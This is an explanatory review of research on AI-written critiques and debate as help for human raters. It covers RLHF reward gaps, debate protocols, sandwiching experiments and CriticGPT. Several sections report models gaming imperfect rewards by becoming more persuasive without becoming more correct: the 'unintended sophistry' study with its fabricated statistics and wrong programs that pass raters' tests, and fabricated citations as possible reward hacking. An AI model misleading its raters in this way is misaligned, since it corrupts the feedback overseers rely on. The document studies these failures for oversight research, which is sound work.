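# AI-written critiques and debate as help for human raters judging persuasive answers

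## What problem are AI critiques and debate meant to solve for human raters?

AI-written critiques and AI debate are meant to help people judge the output of AI systems. Companies train their models partly on the verdicts of human raters, who read answers and score or approve them. Training then pushes the model towards the kind of answer that raters approve. But raters miss subtle errors, and they can approve a wrong answer that is argued confidently and well. Critique assistance gives the rater an AI-written list of possible flaws before the rater decides. In debate, two AIs argue against each other about an answer, and a judge then gives a verdict. The judge is a person in some experiments and another AI model, usually a weaker one, in others. Both methods belong to scalable oversight (some researchers prefer "amplified oversight"), the study of how people can supervise AI systems on tasks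 that they cannot reliably check alone.

### How a verdict becomes a training signal

Developers usually train models on human verdicts with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They first collect human evaluations of a set of model outputs. They then train a second model, the reward model, to imitate those evaluations, because asking a person about every output would cost too much. Finally, they adjust the original model so that the reward model scores its outputs higher.

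Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, separate three rewards in RLHF. The oracle reward is what the developers want, such as a correct answer, and establishing it usually takes experts with no time limit. The human reward is the verdict of a rater, who is often in a hurry. The training reward is an automatic stand-in for the human reward, and it is the only one that acts on the model. If a rater approves a wrong answer because its flawed argument sounded good, the reward model learns to score such arguments highly, and the model being trained is rewarded for producing more of them. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) write in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that when raters cannot tell true outputs from false ones, RLHF trains models merely to sound truthful.

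Wen and colleagues' programming experiment shows how a model can be trained to satisfy a shortcut that raters take to save time. In a pilot study, their human raters checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests. The researchers imitated this habit in training by giving full reward to any program that passed the two simplest tests in the benchmark, whatever it did on harder inputs. This reward correlated with human verdicts at 0.59, almost as well as human raters correlated with one another (0.63) and better than true correctness did (0.49).

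A model can learn to make wrong answers convincing without anyone instructing it to deceive, which Wen and colleagues call "unintended sophistry". The model also doesn't have to know that its answers are wrong. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a system that gives confident answers it knows to be incorrect from one that errs without realizing it, but a rater who approves the answer rewards both equally.

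Replacing human raters with an AI can make some judgments less accurate, even when the AI is better overall. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) built an AI fact-checker that was more accurate overall than their typical human rater but did worse than people on the cases where its own confidence was low. This is a reason to keep people in the process and to ask what help they need.

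### A worked example

In an invented example, a model gives 100 answers, 70 right and 30 wrong. The rater approves 90% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones. The second figure is the false positive rate. Now suppose that training makes the model more persuasive but no more correct, and the false positive rate rises to 70%.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers approved (of 70) | 63 | 63 |
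| Wrong answers approved (of 30) | 12 | 21 |
| Approval | 75% | 84% |
| Rating accuracy | 81% | 72% |

Rating accuracy counts the right answers that the rater approves plus the wrong ones that the rater rejects: 63 + 18 before training, 63 + 9 after it. More generally, if *c* is the share of right answers, *t* the share of right answers approved and *f* the false positive rate, then

approval = *ct* + (1 − *c*)*f*
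accuracy = *ct* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *f*)

A rise in the false positive rate *f* increases approval and reduces the raters' accuracy by the same amount. A developer who watches only approval sees a nine-point improvement and can't tell whether the model has become more accurate. With the original false positive rate, the model would also reach 84% approval if it got 88 out of 100 answers right instead of 70. Persuasion also weakens the incentive to be right. Before training, a right answer was 50 percentage points more likely to win approval than a wrong one, and after training it was only 20 points more likely.

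Wen and colleagues measured these quantities with human raters before and after the model was trained with RLHF, and the false positive rate rose. To keep the comparison fair, they computed that rate only on questions that both versions of the model got wrong.

### What the rater sees and does

A rater with no help reads the question and the model's answer, consults any source material the experimenters allow, and judges the answer. Wen and colleagues gave human raters three minutes to judge an answer about a long passage and ten minutes to judge a program, which the raters could run on their own tests. The raters stated how confident they were that the output was correct, and confidence above 50% counted as approval.

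With critique assistance, the rater reads the same material plus a list of supposed flaws. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, had people look for flaws in summaries of texts. A critic model produced eight comments on each summary. The interface removed duplicates, sorted the rest by the critic's own estimate of how helpful each comment was, and showed raters that estimate. Raters could adopt a comment with a click, edit it, ignore it or write a new one. They also scored each summary from 1 to 7. The critic would list flaws even in a perfect summary if asked, so raters had to decide which comments to believe.

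Consultancy is the one-sided procedure that researchers compare with debate. In the version by Michael and colleagues, a human judge sees a question about a short story and two possible answers, one of them right, but cannot read the story. A single consultant who has read it argues for one answer, which the experimenters pick at random, so the consultant defends the wrong one half the time. The two take turns, with the judge asking questions and the consultant replying. The consultant may also reveal short quotations from the story, which the interface marks as genuine. The judge ends the session when ready and gives a probability for each answer. Michael and colleagues meant this as a worst case of RLHF, deliberately including the dishonesty that training might produce by accident.

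Open consultancy differs from ordinary consultancy only in that the AI chooses which answer to argue for, instead of being randomly assigned one. This is closer to everyday use. A person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is already in a consultancy, as Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) point out in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, but the model wasn't randomly assigned the answer it defends. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a study with human participants, therefore used open consultancy, alone or with an added intervention. The choice of comparison matters a good deal for interpreting the results. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) concede in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* that ordinary consultancy is probably a weak baseline for debate, because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time.

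In a debate, the judge hears both sides. The human judges in Michael and colleagues' study began by recording how likely each answer seemed. Two debaters, who had read the story, then wrote opening statements without seeing each other's. After that, the judge, the first debater and the second debater took turns writing up to 750 characters, and a debater could use up to 250 of those for quotations. The judge saw the two speeches only after both were submitted, because the debater defending the wrong answer often took longer and the delay would have been a clue. After every round, the judge revised the probabilities and either stopped or accepted a small penalty to continue. The judge's score was log₂ *p* − 0.05*t*, where *p* is the final probability given to the right answer and *t* is the number of times the judge asked for more. A judge at 80% would gain from another round only if it raised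 the probability on the right answer above about 83%.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) originally proposed a game in which each AI chooses its own answer. The two may agree, and neither has to lie. Most experiments instead assign each debater a side. Kenton and colleagues also tried an intermediate form, open debate, in which one debater defends the answer it would have given anyway and the other opposes it.

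### Two hypotheses

Critique assistance depends on the hypothesis that checking a flaw someone has pointed out is easier than finding it. Saunders and colleagues give the example of a bug in a program. Another example is a conference timetable, which Zhang and colleagues use for a related purpose. If the timetable must meet 200 requirements and breaks one, an organizer who checks a single requirement at random has a 1 in 200 chance of finding the problem. If a critic names the two clashing entries, the organizer only has to compare those two.

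Critiques may help less with some tasks than with a timetable. Saunders and colleagues note that a critique of a plan for climate change may raise economic questions as hard to judge as the plan itself. A critic may also detect that an answer is poor without being able to explain why. And a rater may be unable to tell a misleading criticism of a good answer from a sound criticism of a bad one, and would then need help judging the criticism too.

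Debate is meant to help human raters judge an AI's criticism by letting a second AI attack it. Irving, Christiano and Amodei give the example of choosing where to go on holiday. One debater proposes Alaska and the other Bali, which sounds warmer. The first objects that the passport for Bali will not arrive in time, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debaters follow a single line of dispute to a point the judge can settle, so the judge can decide without hearing every consideration about the two places.

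This works only if the honest side tends to win. Irving and colleagues base their proposal on the claim that exposing a lie is easier for a debater than telling one convincingly. If so, they hope that two AIs trained to win debates will both end up telling the truth as convincingly as they can. They present the claim as a hypothesis that only experiments can establish in any particular setting. The one experiment in their paper with measured results used an image classifier as the judge.

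The theoretical support for critiques and debate comes from complexity theory, which sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them. In the theory, the human judge is replaced by a fast algorithm that makes no mistakes. If this judge can only check a proposed solution, it can handle the class of problems called NP. If it can referee a debate between two perfect players, it can handle PSPACE, a class that contains NP and probably much more. For example, one debater might state the number of primes up to 2³⁰, about a billion, and also the number in the lower half of that range. If the total is false, the count for at least one half must be false too, and the opponent says which. The first debater then splits that half in the same way, and so on. After thirty halvings the dispute concerns a single number, so the judge can expose the false total by doing some additions and testing whether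 that one number is prime.

Human debates differ from the original theory in important ways. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) note in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that the theory assumed an honest debater could carry out exponentially many steps of computation. They designed protocols in which the honest debater needs only a polynomial number, even against a dishonest debater who can carry out exponentially many. The human judge's weaknesses are harder to fix. People tend to accept arguments whose conclusions they already believe, which Irving and colleagues list among their reasons to worry. Even a correct verdict is a limited safeguard, because a debater can convey information unrelated to the question by choosing among several winning lines of argument, as Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) show mathematically in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*.

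### Testing help on questions with known answers

An experiment on either hypothesis needs someone who knows the right verdicts and a rater who does not. In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, Ajeya Cotra (2021) proposed a method called sandwiching. Researchers choose a task on which the model is more capable than one group of people and less capable than another. The less capable group then tries to reproduce the more capable group's judgements, using the model and whatever help is being tested. The experts stay out until the end, when they mark the results. The remaining gap between non-expert and expert supervision measures how well the help works. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies the same measure to people who ask an AI to build software they could not check themselves.

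*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) simplified the design by leaving the model fixed and using questions with recorded answers in place of experts. Participants chatted freely with an unreliable AI assistant, which is roughly open consultancy. On reading questions with a five-minute limit, people alone got 48.6% right, the model alone got at best 66.9%, and people with the model got 76.8%. Published estimates put expert readers at 93.5%, so using the model closed about 63% of the gap between novices and experts. On specialist exam questions, people got 57.2% right alone and 75.4% with the model, which closed about 55% of the gap to experts' estimated 90%. Each task had only four participants, after the researchers dropped one unusually strong participant from each. Participants also learned the right answer after every question,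 which real raters cannot do.

Researchers may create the less capable group by setting a time limit, picking questions outside the raters' expertise, or substituting a weaker model for the person. They may also hide the source text from the judge while letting the debaters read it, which is called information asymmetry. Irving and colleagues describe this as replacing "thinks better" with "knows more". Hiding the text is convenient, but Kenton and colleagues argue that future AI systems will probably reason better than people as well as have access to more facts, so experiments with hidden texts test only part of the problem.

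### Flaws found, verdicts given, models trained

Studies of assistance measure three outcomes, and success on one does not guarantee success on another. The easiest to measure is the number of flaws raters find, which Saunders and colleagues used as their main measure. Their assisted raters also gave lower scores, but the summaries had no agreed correct score, so the lower scores were not necessarily more accurate.

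Critiques can lower the false positive rate and still reduce accuracy. In the worked example, suppose that critiques cut the false positive rate from 40% to 20% but also make the rater more suspicious of good work, so that approval of right answers drops from 90% to 80%. The rater now catches 24 of the 30 wrong answers instead of 18, but also rejects seven more right answers, so accuracy falls from 81% to 80%. Any test of assistance therefore has to include correct answers as well as flawed ones.

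A better-trained model is a further outcome. Saunders and colleagues left training on assisted ratings to future work, and Kenton and colleagues, whose judges were models, describe accuracy in judging fixed debaters as a proxy for the value of debate in training. The theory predicts accurate supervision only after the debaters have finished adapting to the judge. In the first version of the worked example, the rater's accuracy fell from 81% to 72% because the wrong answers grew more persuasive, while the model became no more correct and the rater treated right answers as before. Testing the rater only on answers from before training would have given 81%.

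## How easily do persuasive wrong answers fool raters who have no help?

Raters who work alone approve many wrong answers, and they may approve more once developers train the model to win approval. In the most direct measurement, by Wen and colleagues, human raters judged answers from the same models before and after RLHF. The share of wrong answers they approved rose from 41–47% to 65–70% for reading questions and from 30% to 48% for programs. A later re-analysis gives serious reason to doubt that ordinary training would produce such models, but it did not retest the human raters.

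### The reading and programming tests

The reading questions come from QuALITY, a collection of questions about passages that average 5,000 tokens (words and word fragments). Groups of three to five people with no time limit had established the right answers. For each question, Wen and colleagues kept only the right answer and the most popular wrong one. The model picked one and argued for it. The programming problems come from APPS, a benchmark with an average of 34 tests per problem. A program counted as correct only if it passed all of them.

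The researchers trained the reading model in two ways. A "task-specific" reward model imitated people's verdicts on arguments about such questions, while a "general" one imitated votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. The researchers rewarded the programming model for passing the two simplest tests, the shortcut described earlier. Both the reading and programming models were small, with about seven billion parameters.

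Thirty-five freelancers, most of them teachers, writers, editors or college students, judged the reading answers. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs. Wen and colleagues started with 45 people for the reading answers and 20 for the programs, then dropped those who cheated, were careless or simply agreed with the model in practice rounds. Raters earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know which version of the model had produced an answer.

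These people were probably more careful than many real raters. Wen and colleagues point out that companies also use feedback from untrained, anonymous users who may spend a minute on a judgement. But three minutes is a tight limit for a passage that would take most people about 15 minutes to read.

### More approval, no more accuracy

| Task and training reward | Change in approval (points) | Raters' error rate, before → after | False positive rate, before → after |
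|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' correctness barely changed. On the reading questions with the general reward, for instance, it was about 52% before training and 50% after.

In the programming result, as in the worked example earlier, approval and the raters' error rate rose by almost the same amount. In the task-specific reading result, the error rate rose by 15.6 points but approval rose by only 6.0. If correctness stayed constant, this implies that raters also rejected more of the right answers. They ended up wrong 58.5% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

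On the reading questions, raters used the full three minutes for answers from both versions of the model. On programs, they spent slightly longer after the model's training (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Less effort therefore doesn't explain the change in their error rate. The rate rose for 71% to 90% of the raters, depending on the set-up, so a few gullible people don't explain it either. On the reading questions, raters also approved more wrong answers with complete confidence.

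Wen and colleagues also trained versions of the models on true correctness instead of the imperfect rewards, and had people judge their answers to 160 of the questions. Those versions became more accurate, and the false positive rate rose much less. This suggests that flaws in the reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, made the wrong answers more convincing.

### How the wrong answers got past the raters

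The reading model invented evidence both before and after training, but did so more convincingly after. On a question about the effect of redirecting funds towards open-access journals, the trained model chose the wrong answer and supported it with made-up economic statistics. One rater agreed, writing that the "statistics indicate that the answer is correct". The model also selected genuine fragments of the passage that seemed to favour a wrong answer, which caused trouble even for raters who checked its quotations.

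Before training, the model often revealed that its answer was wrong by defending one answer and then starting to argue for the other. After training, it argued for one answer throughout, and its reasoning errors were harder to notice.

Wrong programs from the original model usually failed the first test a rater wrote, while those from the trained model could pass all three to five of the rater's tests. In one case, the trained model's program fooled the raters and the original model's did not, even though the trained model's passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests and the original model's passed 58.3%. The trained model's program was also harder to read. In general, the trained model's wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow, so raters relied on tests instead of following the logic. They also contained fewer of the errors that raters look for first,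 such as reading past the end of a list.

Fabricated evidence is common in other models too. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) put 900 questions on law, science and medicine to twelve versions of openly available models. The rate of fabricated citations was 4.8% in models trained only to predict text and 56.7% in those trained further as assistants. Asking for sources sharply increased fabrication in the assistant models. A simple scoring model based only on surface features of the citations scored the assistant models' answers higher 86% of the time, largely because they contained more citations. An AI judge with web search identified the fabrications, and no human raters took part. Naboulsi therefore leaves open whether training rewarded fake citations or the models were just complying with requests for sources.

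### Did ordinary training cause the effect?

Wen and colleagues present unintended sophistry as a result of standard training. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and concluded that bugs may cause much of the effect. During training on the reading questions, the software cut each passage to 482 tokens. They had the AI model GPT-4o check the shortened passages, and it judged that about 88% lacked the information needed to answer. The reward model received no passage, so it could reward an argument only for sounding right. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original code, the trained models chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time. A model with so little information can hardly learn to be right, so almost the only way for it to earn more reward is to argue more convincingly.

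The critics' forum post, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, describes a corrected experiment with the general reward. The critics gave both the model and the reward model the whole passage, switched to a newer model, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% during training. In another run, they kept the newer model and the new prompts but cut the passages again. Accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The original pattern therefore depended on the choice of model or prompts as well as on the missing text.

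Wen and colleagues replied that they had limited the reward model's information on purpose, to imitate people who have no time to check a long article. They added that nobody had instructed the model being trained to deceive or directly rewarded it for doing so, and that cutting long inputs is common in training software. This defence is only partly convincing, because their human raters could look things up in the passage, whereas the reward model could check nothing.

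Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human ratings, the task-specific reading experiment or the programming training. They found that the software also truncated about a third of the programming problems, and that a cap on program length may have encouraged dense code. Still, they would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the programming result. Another weakness of that result is that the training rewarded programs for passing two simple tests, so it isn't surprising that the model learned to write programs that pass simple tests. A reward model trained on real verdicts might also have penalized unreadable code.

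The criticism weakens the claim about ordinary training much more than the claim about raters. Whatever went wrong in the training, raters still approved far more wrong answers from the trained models. It remains unknown how often well-run RLHF produces such models.

Training on human preferences doesn't always make a model more persuasive. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) measured how far texts from a small model shifted the political opinions of 835 people. Training the model to imitate persuasive arguments increased the shift. Then training it to prefer the more persuasive of two arguments added almost nothing (a standardized difference of 0.03). The study tested one model with one training method, and the participants were giving opinions, not looking for errors.

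### Raters with more time or more expertise

Other experiments show that people struggle to spot wrong answers even when nobody has trained the model on a faulty reward. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) recruited high-school graduates to judge AI answers to hard entrance-exam problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. Half the answers were wrong, and participants earned a bonus for each correct verdict. People who saw only the answer approved 60.4% of the right ones and 54.2% of the wrong ones, a gap of only about six points.

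Another group also read an AI-written explanation arguing that the answer was correct. They approved 74.0% of the right answers and 58.0% of the wrong ones. The explanation helped right answers more than wrong ones, so it didn't just persuade raters regardless of whether the answer was correct. But each group had only 25 people, who judged four wrong answers each, so a four-point difference between groups could easily be chance.

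Expertise does not reliably protect raters. In *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026), PhD-level specialists checked claims in AI-written research reports that answered questions from their own fields. The researchers hid test claims among them and planted errors in four-fifths of these, such as a misattributed source or an overgeneralized finding. The specialists knew they had to pass hidden tests to receive full pay, but they judged only 60.8% of the test claims correctly. Marking every test claim as unsupported would have scored about 80%. Because the researchers planted the errors, the result shows how hard it is to find subtle errors in a long technical report, but not how persuasive a model can learn to be.

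The form of the question can also encourage approval. In *Human-AI Interaction* (2026), students compared several models' answers to problems about digital circuits and chose which model was correct. On seven of the problems no model was fully correct, but students labelled a wrong answer as right in 68% of their judgements. Asking which model is correct suggests that one must be, so this figure probably overstates how often students would approve a wrong answer shown on its own.

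### How persuasive current models are

The small models in the 2024 experiment are a poor guide to how persuasive recent models are. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a person or an AI without being told which, and rated the proposal again. The AI systems used across the four experiments included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

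The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, averaged eight hours of paid research and earned bonuses for persuading people. They shifted opinion by 8.3 points more than a chat about a neutral subject did, and AI shifted it by 4.6 points more than they did. In the second experiment, 43 of the debaters returned and practised with a tool that showed what the AI would have said in their place, but AI still led by 4.1 points.

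When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly human speed and message length, it no longer did better than the coached debaters. Without the limit, it replied in under a second with 294 words on average, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. The limit also reduced the number of checkable factual claims per conversation from about 37 to 12.

Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. The number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. The experiment did not vary the number of claims separately from the speed and length of the messages, so the evidence that claims themselves drive persuasion is partly correlational. The evidence that the AI's advantage depends on delivering more text faster is stronger, because the researchers directly varied the speed and length of the messages.

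Participants were also bad at noticing falsehoods. Whether they felt a partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05).

### Why opinions differ from checkable errors

Changing someone's opinion of a policy differs from getting a rater to approve a wrong answer. The policy questions had no agreed right answer, so a shift of several points towards agreement is not necessarily a mistake. The participants weren't looking for errors and earned nothing for being accurate. A rater is supposed to find faults, often has a source text or can run a program, and may need only one decisive check. For example, a crash on a valid input shows that a program is incorrect, however many true statements the answer makes about its design.

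The AI systems in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments were also instructed to persuade, and they could respond to objections in conversations that typically lasted 14 minutes. Raters often see only a finished answer, so the AI can't respond to their objections.

The number of claims could still matter to raters, because checking takes time. Thirty-seven claims in 14 minutes leave a reader at most about 23 seconds to check each one. A rater with three minutes to judge a long, well-sourced answer has to choose what to check, and may miss an error in the rest. Most of the opinion change had disappeared when the researchers surveyed participants again five to ten months later, but such fading wouldn't protect raters, because a mistaken approval can enter the training data the same day.

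Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, tested persuasion on questions that mostly had known answers. People earned money for correct answers on a quiz of ten two-choice questions, while a partner tried to persuade them to pick either the right or the wrong answer. They chose the wrong answer 45.7% of the time when Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued for it, and 35.4% of the time when a paid human did. Some would have chosen wrongly anyway, but Claude's misleading arguments did reduce accuracy compared with taking the quiz alone. Claude was instructed to mislead, unlike the models that Wen and colleagues trained. The quiz takers could not search for answers, so they had less to check against than a rater with a source text.

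Claude's influence weakened as the quiz went on, which Liu and colleagues attribute to people discovering that Claude was unreliable. Raters may not be protected in this way, because they seldom learn which of their past approvals were mistakes.

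## Do AI-written critiques help raters find subtle errors?

Human raters usually find more flaws in an answer when they can read an AI-written critique of it, mostly because they report flaws that the critique lists. The main evidence comes from two experiments at OpenAI, one on summaries in 2022 and one on computer programs in 2024. However, raters often miss the errors that the critic overlooks, and critics also report errors that don't exist.

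### Summaries written to mislead

In Saunders and colleagues' experiment, raters read a passage of roughly 2,000 to 3,800 tokens and a short summary of one aspect of it, such as a story's setting. They had to list as many different flaws in the summary as they could find, with no time limit. Each topic had three summaries. The model that wrote the critiques also wrote one of the summaries, and a person wrote the other two, one honest and one meant to mislead. Six raters worked on each topic, two per summary, one with critiques and one without.

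The writers of the misleading summaries each tried to plant a severe flaw that would take a reader a long time to find. A summary might contradict an obscure part of the passage or leave out an important detail that was easy to overlook. Each writer recorded the planted flaw, so the researchers knew what a careful rater should find.

Raters reported about 50% more flaws when they had critiques. They took most of these from the critic's list and edited only 15% of the ones they adopted. They found flaws in 78% of the model's own summaries, up from 54% without critiques, and the mean score fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. The biggest increase was in minor flaws, but raters also found more major and critical ones.

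A longer list of flaws could just mean that raters accepted the critic's bad suggestions. To check this, the people who had written the misleading summaries read the raters' reports, looked for the planted flaw, and decided whether each reported flaw was real.

| Misleading summaries | Raters without critiques | Raters with critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Found the planted flaw | 27% | 45% |
| Share of reported flaws that were real | 73% | 71% |
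| Real flaws reported per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |

The 45% and 27% each have a standard error of about five points, so the 18-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The share of reported flaws that were real barely changed, which suggests that raters did not become much less careful about what they accepted. But because they reported more flaws, the number of mistaken ones also rose, from about 0.23 to 0.39 per summary. Even with critiques, raters missed the planted flaw more than half the time.

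Raters found more flaws when they saw more critiques. In an earlier version of the experiment, raters working alone found 0.74 flaws per summary, those who saw four critiques found 1.06, and those who saw eight found 1.31. The raters with eight critiques took no longer than those with none, about six and a quarter minutes.

Saunders and colleagues trained the critic to imitate criticisms by people from the same pool as the raters, so the experiment partly shows that raters benefit from the kinds of criticism their colleagues make. The critic was unlikely to raise a point that no rater would have thought of. The task was also fairly easy, taking people up to about ten minutes, and the researchers describe the result as a proof of concept.

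The researchers had first tried something closer to ordinary RLHF, in which raters compare two answers and choose the better one. The answers had no agreed ranking, so the researchers treated the combined verdict of a panel of five unassisted people as correct. Critiques made comparisons faster. Critiques written by people also brought a single rater's choices significantly closer to the panel's, but the improvement from model-written critiques was small enough to be noise. Measuring an effect this way took far more labelling than counting flaws, so the researchers switched to counting flaws.

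The panel was also a poor standard for subtle errors. If five unassisted people all overlook an error, a rater who finds it with a critic's help and changes their choice counts as wrong. Counting flaws avoids this problem but doesn't measure whether the rater's final choice improves.

### Training a critic on inserted bugs

Two years later, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) tested critiques on a harder and more practical task. The critic, CriticGPT, was a model from the GPT-4 family that reviewed Python code written by ChatGPT. The human reviewers were contractors from the pool that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT. They had a median of five years' Python experience, could run the code, and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each review.

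Contractors made most of the training data by inserting a subtle bug into a program from ChatGPT and describing it as if they had just found it in a code review. They were also supposed to check that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. The researchers didn't strictly enforce this requirement, but it made the bugs noticeably harder to find.

The same contractor then ranked four critiques of the altered program, three written by models and one made from the contractor's own description of the bug. The researchers used these rankings to train CriticGPT with RLHF, a method that could in principle teach the critic merely to sound right. The inserted bug reduces that risk because the contractor knows about at least one real problem and can check whether a critique mentions it.

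When asked for critiques, both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught substantially more inserted bugs than the contractors did. In blind comparisons, contractors preferred the models' critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time. McAleese and colleagues attribute the contractors' weaker results mainly to shorter reviews, followed by unfamiliarity with particular programming libraries and the difficulty of the bugs. They expect that some people could outperform the models.

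The researchers also tested the critics on bugs that ChatGPT had produced by itself. The bugs came from programs that an earlier contractor had given a low score, along with a clear description of the problem. In the team condition, a contractor started from CriticGPT's comments and could delete, edit or add to them.

| ChatGPT's own bugs | Human alone | CriticGPT alone | Human with CriticGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
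| Coverage of severe problems | Lowest | Higher | Higher, similar to CriticGPT alone |
| Invented bugs and trivial complaints | Fewest | Most | In between |
| Preferred to a human's critique | – | 62.8% | 60.4% |

Contractors working with CriticGPT found more problems than contractors alone and raised fewer false alarms than CriticGPT alone. They often deleted CriticGPT's comments and less often added their own, so they mainly filtered its list. Adding a contractor to CriticGPT would have done little to make the list of bugs more complete.

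### What planted flaws can measure

When researchers plant an error in a program, they can score a critique by checking whether it mentions that error. McAleese and colleagues' contractors agreed with one another much more often on this question than on whether a critique was complete or contained trivial complaints. Critics trained without these altered programs performed far worse, though a GPT-4 model did the scoring in that comparison.

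Planted flaws can differ from real ones in both difficulty and kind. In McAleese and colleagues' study, the inserted bugs were harder to find and more severe than the natural ones. But people had already caught every natural bug in that comparison, which makes the sample too easy. The errors that matter most for RLHF are natural ones that raters missed, and neither set represents them well. Because of its training, CriticGPT also tended to skip kinds of error that contractors rarely inserted when it ran without the additional search described below.

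AI critics are especially likely to miss omissions. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave them to recent AI models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. Together they caught 93, and the seven they all missed were deletions. A critic can check a false statement against the surrounding text, but it can notice a deletion only if it knows what should have been there. No human raters took part, and Litvak did not count false alarms, so a system could have scored well partly by flagging passages indiscriminately.

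McAleese and colleagues came closest to testing whether critiques help raters find naturally occurring errors that earlier raters had missed. They ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a contractor had rated "flawless". Most of these answers weren't code, although CriticGPT was trained mainly on code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, another contractor reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of these cases judged that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When contractors re-rated "flawless" answers without critiques, they gave similarly low ratings only 6% of the time.

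The comparison between 24% and 6% overstates how much the critique helped individual raters. The 24% covers only answers that the critic had flagged as suspicious, and these may have been worse on average. Flagging them is still useful because it directs a second look to the answers that most need it. But there was no independent record of the errors, so some contractors may also have accepted a convincing complaint about a good answer.

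### Coverage against false alarms

In one example from McAleese and colleagues, CriticGPT's critique mixes an important finding with a poor one. Someone asks for a function that opens files only if they are inside a folder called "/safedir", and ChatGPT writes one that checks whether the file's path begins with "/safedir". CriticGPT points out that this is insecure, because files in a different folder whose name starts the same way would also pass. It also complains that the program opens files only for reading, although the request never mentioned writing to them. In a critique of an encryption program, CriticGPT described at least one bug that didn't exist.

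A critic that makes more comments will catch more real bugs and raise more false alarms. McAleese and colleagues built a search procedure to control the balance:

1. The procedure forces the critic to quote a piece of the code, so that it has to comment on it, and generates four possible continuations.
2. It keeps the two continuations that the reward model scores highest and extends each with another quotation and comment, again in four ways.
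3. After four such rounds it has 28 candidate critiques, four from the first round and eight from each of the others.
4. It chooses the candidate with the highest value of *r* + *λn*, where *r* is the reward model's score, *n* is the number of quoted passages and *λ* is a weight that the researchers set.

A larger *λ* favours longer critiques. At the standard setting, CriticGPT commented on four passages on average. Raising *λ* increased coverage of severe problems, but also the number of invented bugs and trivial complaints. For a given level of coverage, human–CriticGPT teams raised fewer false alarms than CriticGPT alone could at any setting of *λ*.

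McAleese and colleagues don't know which balance would produce the best training data. To find out, they would have to collect a separate set of assisted ratings for each setting and train a model on each set, which they considered too expensive.

For software developers, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, express the choice as a formula. If a comment is correct with probability *p*, its expected value is

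*pS* − *V* − (1 − *p*)*F*

where *S* is the cost that a correct comment saves, *V* is the cost of checking the comment and *F* is the damage from a false alarm. The comment is worth showing when *p* is greater than (*V* + *F*)/(*S* + *F*). Suppose that checking takes 5 minutes and a false alarm wastes another 15. A comment about a bug that would cost two hours is worth showing if it has more than a 15% chance of being right. A comment about a slip that would cost 6 minutes needs more than a 95% chance. This is why a critic can be right about most small points and still waste a reader's time.

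OpenAI set its deployed code reviewer to raise few false alarms, even if it missed some bugs, because developers stop using a tool that bothers them too often. Developers changed their code after 52.7% of its comments. That is a rough sign of usefulness, since people can act on a mistaken comment or ignore a correct one. Trębacz and colleagues also found that a reviewer caught more bugs and raised fewer false alarms when it could read the whole code base and run the code, so the balance between the two depends on what the critic can check.

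They make the opposite choice for the automatic checks used in training, where they accept false alarms in order to catch as many mistakes as possible. False alarms are a bigger problem for human raters who produce training data, because a rater who believes one may reject a good answer.

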